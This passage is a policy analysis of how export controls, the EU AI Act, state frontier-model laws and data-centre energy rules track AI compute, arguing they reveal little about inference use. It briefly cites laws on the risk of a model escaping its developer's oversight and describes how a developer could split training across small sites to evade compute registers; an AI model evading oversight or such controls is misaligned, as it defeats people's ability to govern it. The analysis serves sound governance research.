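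An older control adds a test based on the customer's share of a data centre's computing power. Since 2023, BIS has required a licence for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS now interprets this to include a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. A Chinese company's rental of 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data centre can therefore require a licence, even though it is below 12 million TPP. Renting 1,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a large one can also require a licence, because that exceeds 12 million TPP even though it is only 5 per cent of the centre.

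According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or supplies models for a user in a restricted one. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the threshold by having a Singaporean contractor rent the chips and train a model for it, at least if the supplier knows of the arrangement.

### The records and the monthly reports

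A chip supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers to show that it did not know of a prohibited use. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies from restricted countries. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The supplier must also warn the data centre that a later change to restricted use would need BIS's permission.

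These duties create a record of who rents from whom, but private companies hold most of it. Suppliers must be able to produce the information but don't have to file it regularly. The rule requires two kinds of filing outside the licensing process, both from suppliers.

| Record | Contents | When BIS receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | the data centre's screening of its customers, including ownership and control | if it asks |
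| Recommender-system filing | the customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks performed, among other details | when a supplier relies on the exemption |
| Monthly shipment report | parties, parents, destination, product, TPP, quantity and date | by the first business day of the next month |

The monthly reports concern Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to China. Shipments to these countries now need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and BIS receives the monthly reports. A&O Shearman and Morrison Foerster say the exporter is responsible for these reports. Katten says the same in its fuller explanation, but in one place it assigns them to the American recipients.

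The most detailed account of the contents is a summary of the rule in the National Law Review (2026). A report must identify:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the export-control classification, product name and stock number
- the TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

Suppose a supplier ships 10,000 B200s, or 360 million TPP, to an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia in March 2027. It would have to report the shipment by April 1, and BIS would learn where the chips had gone and which company had received them. If the cloud company then used the chips to serve a chatbot for five years, it would not have to add anything to that report. The listed contents do not include utilisation, the models on the chips or the number of tokens they process. "Additional end users" might include a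 tenant known at the time of shipment, but would not include tenants who arrived later.

WilmerHale notes that the 12 million TPP control has no exception for data centres that US companies operate. The American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese customer, even though it could import the chips without one.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems is the only part of the 12 million TPP control that depends directly on what the chips compute. These systems rank, filter or suggest products and content, as in online shops and social media feeds. To qualify, a customer must use the computing power only for that purpose, and a system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. A shop that used the same chips for recommendations during the day and a chatbot at night would lose the exemption.

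To check such a claim, BIS would need evidence of what ran on the chips, but the filing's only known contents are the customer, the TPP and the supplier's checks. Katten also points out that BIS's explanation of the rule contradicts the exemption itself. The explanation lets operators already serving recommender systems continue for 90 days and then requires a licence, but the exemption removes the need for one.

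### A customer who rents chips to serve a model

Suppose a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to run an openly published model for users in Europe, and never trains anything. The 2024 proposal would not have required a report on this use, even if an American provider owned the data centre. Under the 2026 rule, the arrangement needs a licence because the company has access to 15.8 million TPP. If the chips are already in Norway, the operator must obtain it. An operator that was providing this service before the rule appeared has 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, if it wants to continue.

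For this customer, data on access is clearly better than data on ownership. An ownership register would list only the Norwegian operator, while BIS would learn of the Chinese tenant and the size of its rental from a licence application. BIS reviews applications case by case and could make regular reports on use a condition of approval, but the rule's standard reports do not cover use.

The new control would not apply if the company rented the same chips in Virginia. It covers exports and changes of use within a foreign country, and the National Law Review article explains that chips in an American data centre have not been exported. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have required American providers to identify such customers.

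The threshold is also a rate, and its published elements include no minimum duration. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a single day has access to more than 12 million TPP but uses only 24,000 chip-hours. Another that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold but uses 6.1 million chip-hours, about 255 times as many, so it could do far more inference without a licence.

Some customers rent "bare-metal" servers, which are whole physical machines without the provider's software on them. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) questions whether such rentals to Chinese users remain viable, since the customer may be the exclusive user of the exported hardware. The provider can count the machines and the months of the lease, which is enough to apply a TPP threshold, but it may not know which model is running or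 who sends it questions.

### A customer who buys outputs through an API

A Chinese company that buys answers through an API does not rent chips. The model's operator chooses which machines to use and usually processes requests from many customers together. One of the harder questions about the rule is whether the company has "access" to the operator's computing power.

According to Holland & Knight, BIS explains that the phrase "for an entity" covers a data centre's customer that is "providing SI models to" a company from a restricted country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also says a licence is needed when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models for such companies. Handing over a model's parameters would clearly be providing a model. Selling its answers might also count in the ordinary commercial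 sense, although the buyer never receives the model. The rule's aims include "running" models, which supports the broader reading that selling answers counts. However, its threshold is based on "access" to TPP, which fits a customer who rents computing power better than one who buys tokens.

The broad reading leaves open how much TPP the buyer receives. Suppose a Singaporean company serves its model on 5,000 H100s, and Chinese customers account for 4 per cent of its tokens. Together the chips have 79 million TPP, well over the threshold. If only the Chinese customers' share counts, the figure is about 3.2 million, and they would need more than 15 per cent of the tokens to exceed the threshold. Calculating that share requires records of tokens by customer, which companies do not have to keep under the known diligence and filing rules.

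Counting the whole fleet would be simpler, but then one small Chinese customer could make a large service subject to the rule. Counting by tokens would be more proportionate, and would turn an access threshold into a limited measure of inference use. BIS could specify the counting method in its final rule or in guidance.

Neither method would produce any information about a developer that runs its own model on its own chips in the United States. There is no tenant for a provider to identify, and when the developer's own staff use the model, there is no outside customer either.

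### BIS's authority and the Remote Access Security Act

The rule departs from BIS's earlier position. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a cloud provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. For example, a person in Beijing who uses a chip in Singapore receives only the results.

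BIS's legal argument for the new rule rests on its authority over chips, not cloud services. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control the export and re-export of American items and their transfer within a foreign country, and BIS has long set conditions on how buyers may use them. It now treats a data centre's change from permitted to prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same rack under the same owner.

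WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule. The case for that authority seems strongest for new shipments, where BIS can refuse a licence because of what the buyer intends to do. It is weaker for an operator that imported its chips lawfully and has merely taken on a new tenant, because only the service changes. WilmerHale also says the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences for existing services would lift.

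BIS also maintains that the 2023 control has always covered data centres whose main remote user is a company from a restricted country, and it encourages companies that violated the control to come forward. Companies that relied on the earlier cloud advice have a reasonable complaint, since the 2023 text did not expressly mention remote computing. That complaint may be hard to pursue in court, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging federal agencies.

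The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer legal authority by extending the 2018 act to remote access through cloud services. BIS urged Congress to pass the bill, which critics can cite as evidence that the agency thought it lacked the power. That is plausible, but agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have. WilmerHale reported on November 18, 2026 that the bill had some support from both parties but had not become law. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Even if it passes, BIS would have to decide whether to ask providers how much their customers use the chips, as well as how many they can access.

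## Frontier-model laws and data-centre energy rules

Export controls apply to chips and the customers who rent them. Laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, apply to developers whose training runs exceed a certain size. Energy rules apply to data centres that can draw more than a certain amount of power. A government could not use any of these rules to find out how much inference a company runs. Energy rules come closest, because some cover a site's total annual electricity use, but that total doesn't separate the electricity used to train a chatbot from the electricity used to serve it.

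### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the 2023 American threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model described earlier would cross the EU threshold after about 24 trillion training tokens, or 39 days on ten thousand H100s at 30 per cent utilisation.

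A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The duty to notify is the same whether the model has a hundred users or a hundred million.

Some inference counts towards the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Recital 111 includes generating synthetic data (training text written by a model), along with pre-training and fine-tuning. If everything the model writes counts as synthetic data, a run a tenth the size of the reinforcement-learning example above would be just over the European threshold. The Act is clearer on this than the American proposal of 2024, but both leave out inference for users.

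Providers must also keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the number of parameters, the training compute, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of openly published models are exempt from this duty unless the model has systemic risk.

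The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act contains a form for this documentation, with an entry for inference. A provider chooses a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and states how many operations the model needs for it. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that would be about 1.4 × 10¹⁶. To estimate the model's monthly inference compute, the AI Office would also need the number of such tasks it performed that month, which the form does not include.

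*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies the Act's threshold as "silent" on inference, like those in the 2023 US order and Britain's non-statutory code. That is right about what triggers the duties, but the documentation form is a small exception, since it includes the compute used per unit of inference, though not the number of units.

### Annex XIII and the number of users

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when its training compute is below the threshold. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision. Five concern the model: its parameters, its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its performance on tests. The other two concern its reach: its impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high if the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union, and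 its number of registered end-users.

These two criteria are the only ones in the Act's test for systemic risk that concern what happens after training, and both count user accounts. Suppose one provider has 10,000 business users who each process 100,000 tokens a day, while another has 500 who run coding agents and each process 100 million. The first provider handles a billion tokens a day and meets the presumption, which requires 10,000 business users. The second handles 50 billion, which takes fifty times as much computing if the two models are the same size, but it doesn't meet the presumption because it has only a twentieth of the users needed.

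The number of registered users is also a poor measure of how many people use a model. One business account may belong to a company that has built the model into an app with a million customers, none of whom has registered with the provider. The count may also include accounts that nobody has used for a year.

Regulators can reasonably consider a model's reach, since a failure in a widely used model can harm many people at once even if each of them uses it little. The Commission consults the criteria when deciding whether to designate a model, but they do not require providers to report user numbers regularly. The Commission can also ask a provider for further information needed to assess compliance. It could use that power to ask about inference, much as BIS could have used its open-ended questions, but it would have to connect the request to one of the Act's existing duties.

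Some inference would be hard to cover even with such a request. As Ansari points out, the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it, so a provider that openly publishes a model's parameters may not know how much others run it. Ansari also cites Pistillo's legal finding that the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the duties mean for inference there.

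### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The two-stage model whose status was unclear under the BIS definition is therefore a frontier model in California.

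Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must arise in one of a few ways, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

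One duty in SB 53 deals with developers' internal inference. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The developer's framework must also cover these risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

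This law addresses internal deployment more directly than any other discussed so far, but it requires only a risk assessment and specifies no quantities. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of an unreleased model as coding agents in March and 100,000 in June. If its staff conclude in both months that the risk is low, the two summaries can be almost identical. A careful developer would probably mention the increase, because more copies produce more work for human overseers to check, but the statute doesn't require it to. The office would also have no common unit for comparing companies. Outside researchers can't compare them either, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

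The revenue test is loosely connected to inference, since developers earn much of their income by selling access to models. But it counts all revenue, so a company like Google meets it on advertising revenue alone. A cloud company that runs other developers' models but has not trained a frontier model itself does not count as a frontier developer, however many tokens it processes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.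 An incident report could reveal that a model was running, but only after a safety incident.

Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier developers. To the extent that it identifies them by training compute or revenue, as California and New York do, its triggers will leave the same gap.

### What European data centres report

Since 2024 the EU has required data centres to report their energy use each year. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 sets out what they must report under the Energy Efficiency Directive. It covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, which counts computing equipment but not cooling or lighting. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so about 49 such servers, or 392 chips, would reach that threshold. That is about half the number of chips in the BIS remote-access threshold.

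Operators file by May 15 for the previous calendar year. They separately report the electricity used by the whole site and by its computing equipment, along with water use, waste heat, renewable energy and the volume of data entering and leaving. The Commission publishes the results only as totals for countries and the EU.

Electricity consumption is a better guide to activity than installed capacity, because an idle site uses much less electricity than a busy one. It also puts a ceiling on inference, since a site cannot have used more energy to run models than it used for all its computing. But it reveals very little about how much inference the site did below that ceiling. For example, 95 servers with 758 H100s between them, drawing on average 70 per cent of their rated power, use about 5.9 gigawatt-hours a year. If they train models all year at 30 per cent utilisation, they perform about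 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If they serve models at 5 per cent, they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The operator would report the same electricity figure in either case, or for non-AI work such as weather simulation that drew the same power.

Even an official who knew that the whole site served a chatbot could not work out how many queries it had answered. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a paper calling for data-centre transparency, cites estimates of between 0.24 and 3 watt-hours per query to a language model. On those figures, 5.9 gigawatt-hours is enough for 2 billion to 25 billion queries.

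The data-traffic figures are a poor guide to inference because text takes up so little data, even though every answer has to leave the building. A site of this size could produce about 46 million 500-token answers a day, as calculated earlier, or roughly 100 gigabytes. That is about as much data as 30 hours of high-definition video, so a modest streaming service in the same building would hide it.

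### American surveys of data centres

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Energy Department, does not yet run a national survey of data centres. In March 2026 it announced three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies there and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one data centre.

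On November 27 the EIA proposed a permanent annual survey, Form EIA-872, for data centres with an IT design capacity of at least one megawatt, enough for about 780 H100s. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects 1,400 respondents to spend 12,200 hours a year on it, or about 8.7 hours each. BIS had estimated 333 hours for each company under its 2024 proposal, if 15 companies had to report. This suggests that a yearly form with standard questions takes far less time than written answers to questions about training and testing, though the EIA would also be asking about a much simpler subject.

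The EIA is accepting comments until January 26, 2027, and plans to run the survey later that year, covering 2026. It would collect data on energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", and would publish only aggregate figures. Voltgrid News found no list of questions in the notice, nor any statement on whether companies must respond. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) had said in April that the agency was moving towards a mandatory survey. The EIA has some reason for caution, because in 2024 it used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners and stopped after two of them sued, as CNA's *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use* reports.

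Even the total electricity use of data centres is uncertain. A Harvard-led study estimated that 403 large American sites used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* explains that the researchers multiplied each site's maximum capacity by an assumed level of activity. They had to estimate because no official body measures what the sites use. The EIA survey would provide those measurements, which would help anyone planning power stations, but it would not show how much electricity went to training, inference or ordinary web hosting unless the agency added a question about workloads.

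Congress has passed a bill that would create a second source of data. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would require electricity companies to report their sales to data centres separately, according to a senator's fact sheet described in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 249 votes to 176 and sent it to President Trump, who was expected to sign it. Sales figures would leave out the electricity that data centres generate on site, which Mother Jones calls a rapidly growing part of the sector.

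Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026, would cover sites above 50 megawatts that house equipment for AI training, inference or deployment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) says operators would report their environmental impacts every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish the reports without confidential commercial information. Equipment for inference could bring a site under the bill, but the operator would not have to report how much inference took place. The bill has not passed either chamber, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after January 3, 2027.

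Texas has asked for more detail than the federal government. Its grid operator, ERCOT, sent data-centre projects a survey of more than 250 questions on energy, water, tax breaks and local effects, and 95 per cent of them responded. ERCOT keeps the individual answers confidential. It asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish basic facts such as energy use and location, but only six had indicated by December 3 that they were open to it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Companies that will not publish a site's electricity use are unlikely to volunteer how many tokens it processes, although the high response rate suggests that they will answer a government in confidence.

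### Malaysia's disclosure plan

On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many GPUs (the chips most AI systems run on) they import. The government also wants the sites' locations and the names of the operators and large cloud companies behind them. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects are operating.

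The minister wants to stop companies from importing restricted American chips for a Malaysian data centre and then shipping them elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that he has since narrowed the plan to GPUs under US export controls. The Digital Ministry expects to present a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it, so the details may change.

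Chip numbers and electricity use are more informative together than separately. Servers holding 1,000 imported H100s can draw up to about 1.3 megawatts. If the site that imported them used only 100 kilowatts on average, that would suggest most of the chips were idle, not yet installed or no longer there. An average of a megawatt would be consistent with the chips being in use, but wouldn't show what they were being used for.

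Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* questions whether power consumption can be used to count chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws its full rated power, and processors, memory, networking and cooling also use electricity. The article concludes that Malaysia would need physical inspections or a way to track individual chips. This is a fair objection to an exact count, but a rough count could still help officials looking for a warehouse of missing chips.

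Malaysia may also use the new disclosures to collect information on data centres' customers. Johari told a newspaper that his ministry had no details of the centres' Chinese customers and would gather customer information "on an ongoing basis". Royce Tan, an MBSB Research analyst quoted by The Straits Times, warned that companies that rent out only the building and its power may know little about who ultimately uses the chips inside. They would know even less about which models those users run.

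### The rules compared

Filings under the model laws and the energy rules are also hard to combine. Developers file by model and data centres file by site, but a model may run at dozens of sites, each of which may run hundreds of models. A regulator with both sets of filings could not match a model to the electricity used to serve it. The table also includes the monthly reports under the BIS remote-access rule for comparison.

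| Rule | Trigger | Quantity reported | Frequency | What it shows about inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | training compute; operations for a sample task, under the voluntary code | one notice per model; documents on request | cost of one task, but not how many tasks |
| California SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million revenue | no set quantity; summaries of risk from internal use | every three months, or another reasonable schedule | possible risks of internal use, but no volume |
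| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | same as California | no set quantity; safety incidents | within 72 hours of an incident | only use connected with an incident |
| BIS remote-access rule | licence-free chip shipments to US companies in five countries | number of chips and TPP | monthly | where capacity went |
| EU data-centre scheme | 500 kW of installed IT power | electricity, water and data traffic, among others | yearly | a ceiling on energy spent on inference |
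| Form EIA-872, proposed | 1 MW of IT design capacity | energy consumption and site characteristics | yearly | a similar ceiling |
| Malaysia's plan | data centres with US-controlled GPUs | GPU imports and electricity use | not yet set | whether the chips seem to be running |

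## Why capacity and training figures do not show inference use

A government cannot tell from chip counts and training totals how many copies of a model are running, how much they produce, or how well they perform. A model often does better work when it spends more computation on each question, so one trained below a legal threshold may perform like one trained above it.

### One cluster, three uses

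Take a cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, the threshold in the 2024 BIS proposal. At 16 bits, that is about 101,000 H100s. The owner could use it to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, which at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 29 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

The owner could instead serve a finished model with 100 billion active parameters. Each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so at an assumed 10 per cent utilisation the cluster would produce 50 million tokens a second:

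(10²⁰ × 0.1) ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁷ tokens per second

That is a million answers in progress at once, each at 50 tokens a second, which is several times as fast as most people read. The owner could also leave the cluster idle. BIS's notice in the Federal Register (2024) carries over the contents of the cluster report from the executive order, and the report would be the same in all three cases.

Even an official who knew that the cluster only served models could not work out how much it produced, because output also depends on utilisation and model size. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 1 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, and models differ widely in size. The table gives the cluster's output in tokens per second over those ranges.

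| Active parameters | 1% utilisation | 10% utilisation | 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 25 million | 250 million | 500 million |
| 100 billion | 5 million | 50 million | 100 million |
| 500 billion | 1 million | 10 million | 20 million |

The highest figure is 500 times the lowest. In streams of 50 tokens a second, the range is from 20,000 to 10 million.

Some of these tokens are input, which the model has to read before it can answer. If users send four tokens for every one they get back, 50 million tokens a second includes only 10 million of output, or 200,000 streams. Depending on the length of the answers, 50 million output tokens could be 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each second, or 1,000 chains of reasoning of 50,000 tokens.

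A training total does not show inference use either, because models of very different sizes can have the same total. By the usual approximation, 10²⁶ operations could train a model of 100 billion parameters on 167 trillion tokens, or one of a trillion parameters on 17 trillion. The larger model needs ten times as much computing for every token it serves. Developers have been moving towards smaller models trained on more data, which need less computing to run. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that model size, relative to the size that would make the best use of the training compute, halves about every 15 months. If that continues, newer models with the same training total will be able to serve more tokens on the same chips.

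Even the research literature lacks the number of answers a model generates, which is needed to compare its inference compute with its training compute. In an appendix, Ord gives typical figures for a model at the level of GPT-4, with a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer, but he puts a question mark for the number of answers. Under his simplified formula, inference compute overtakes training compute after 10 billion answers, or 30 billion with the factors he leaves out (6 for training and 2 for inference).

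### A hundred sites instead of one

Now suppose the owner divides the same chips among a hundred sites, with about 1,000 H100s at each. Each site has a peak of 10¹⁸ operations per second, a hundredth of the BIS threshold, so none has to be reported. At 8 bits, a model with a trillion total parameters fits on two servers of eight H100s, so each site has room for about 60 copies. Together, the sites still produce 50 million tokens a second.

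Each site sends out about 500,000 tokens a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 16 megabits per second, which an ordinary home internet connection could carry. The sites do not need to exchange data with each other.

Conventional training could not continue over a 100 Mbit/s connection between sites. At every step, the chips training a trillion-parameter model combine 16-bit updates totalling two terabytes. Sending that much once takes about 44 hours at 100 Mbit/s, but under a minute over a single link at 300 Gbit/s, the speed in the BIS definition, and a real cluster spreads the traffic over thousands of links. One site working alone would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent utilisation. A definition based on fast links and high peak arithmetic speed therefore fits training well, at least as developers have usually done it.

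Newer training methods weaken that reasoning. One family, DiLoCo, lets each site train its own copy of a model for multiple steps before exchanging compressed updates with the other sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates a developer who hides a training run this way. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s and a 100 Mbit/s connection, and the developer has about two years.

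| Training compute | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

In the largest of these runs, only about 39 per cent of the arithmetic would be as useful as in a single cluster. The model would also have to be small to fit the sites, so it would be only as good as a well-proportioned model trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate is also a long extrapolation, because the simulator's main efficiency figures come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, and the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

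Splitting up a very large training run is possible but expensive, whereas a serving business can be split up for little more than the cost of some duplicated equipment and spare capacity. Many companies would do this anyway to be close to their users. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revision of his essay, Ord (2025) expects data-centre monitoring, customer checks and export controls to become less effective as more companies can supply inference.

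### Adding memory to the test

The limit of 16 H100s in the simulation comes from an international agreement that researchers at MIRI have proposed. The agreement would ban very large training runs and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. That limit is several thousand times lower than the BIS threshold, and all hundred sites above would exceed it. To stay below it, their owner would need more than 6,000 sites.

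*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also from MIRI, argues that this limit needs a second test, for memory. Fifty A100s, the chip Nvidia sold before the H100, have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s and would not have to be registered. But they hold 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s, so they can train a much larger model. The paper recommends registering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory.

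The memory test reduces the largest model that an unregistered site could train on its own from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50 per cent more. These figures come from the same simulator and have the same weaknesses. The paper is also inconsistent about who would have to register. It sets the limit at 1,280 gigabytes but later says that only clusters with 4,000 or more would be affected, which would exempt most of the sites the new test is meant to cover.

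A memory limit would cover more of the hardware that suits inference. Under the computing limit alone, a company could keep 107 of Nvidia's H20s at one site without registering them, because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. The memory limit would allow 13, because each chip has 96 gigabytes of memory.

The limit is still much looser for serving than for training. A training site has to store updates and other working values for every parameter, which the paper's numbers imply takes about 14 bytes each. Serving at 8 bits takes one byte per parameter, plus some working memory for each user. The 1,280 gigabytes that limit training to 91 billion parameters can therefore hold a trained model with a trillion. Because the purpose is to find hidden training runs, the paper lists it as an advantage that cloud servers for inference would fall well below the limit. Memory is also a measure of capacity,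 like peak arithmetic, so a registered site would report the same number of gigabytes whether or not it served anyone.

### When a ceiling is enough

Capacity still puts an upper limit on use, and for some purposes that is all a government needs. Suppose officials want to know who could run a million streams of a model with 100 billion active parameters. A company with 100 H100s could run at most about 20,000, even if the chips ran at their peak 8-bit rate, so the officials can rule it out without asking what it does with its chips.

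The limit is much less informative for a large company. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At their peak 8-bit rate, these could run about 340 million streams of the same model, far more than OpenAI could reach at any normal utilisation. OpenAI's actual use could rise tenfold, from 1 to 10 per cent of the limit, without any change in the number of chips.

The count also has to include nearly all the chips. If a register missed 5 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would leave out a million, or about ten clusters of the size in the example above. At 10 per cent utilisation, those chips could run ten million streams. Coverage of 95 per cent would be good enough for industry-wide statistics but would not rule out a large hidden service run by a particular company or country.

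None of the reporting rules described so far comes close to that coverage. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* supports a register in which owners would report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. It also discusses chips whose location can be verified by how quickly they respond to signals from known servers, but existing hardware lacks this feature and owners cannot always add it. A new register could therefore include nearly all future chips but miss many older ones for as long as they are in use.

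A ceiling therefore works best for small chip holders in a country that has counted almost all of its chips. It would also suit an agreement that limited hardware directly, because a country with few chips can't do much training or inference. It is of little use for tracking the few companies that do most of the inference.

### More computation per question

The gap in what training totals show about ability has attracted more research than the gap in scale. Ord argues that a developer could stay under a training threshold and make up the difference when the model answers. He offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten: each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would come out at:

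24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8

That is about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The model would be below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ but would perform as if it were above the American and Californian thresholds of 10²⁶.

The main limitation, as Ord notes, is that many methods of using more inference stop bringing improvement at some point, and getting past that point takes new research. He thought this research was moving quickly, and cited OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model. In the first version of his essay, he warned that inference scaling could "break" the use of training thresholds. In the revised version, he says more cautiously that it complicates their use, and that governments need not abandon them because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute.

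Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument in August 2026, in a fellowship project at MIRI, using published test scores and estimates of training compute. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 per cent, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires roughly 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). The two token counts he quotes give a smaller increase, of about 14 times (1.2 orders of magnitude).

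He concludes that the results weaken Ord's argument, but he and Ord agree on how much training a given increase in inference can replace. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, one order of magnitude of inference is worth 1 ÷ 1.4, or 0.71, orders of magnitude of training, which is almost exactly Ord's rule. The lower figure would favour Ord. Counting operations instead of tokens would too, because a model with less training is usually smaller and needs less arithmetic per token.

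They disagree about how far extra inference can make up for less training. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in models from every half-year he examined, and that models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. If the plateau comes after a hundredfold increase in inference, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would perform like one trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones.

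The evidence for a fixed plateau isn't strong. The number of tokens at which models did best has generally risen over time, and Ruiloba Portilla says he has too little data to tell whether the plateaus are weakening. Scores can also level off because the models are close to full marks. More importantly, the study doesn't cover repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and software or another model picks the best. This is an obvious way to use 10,000 times as much compute on one problem, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

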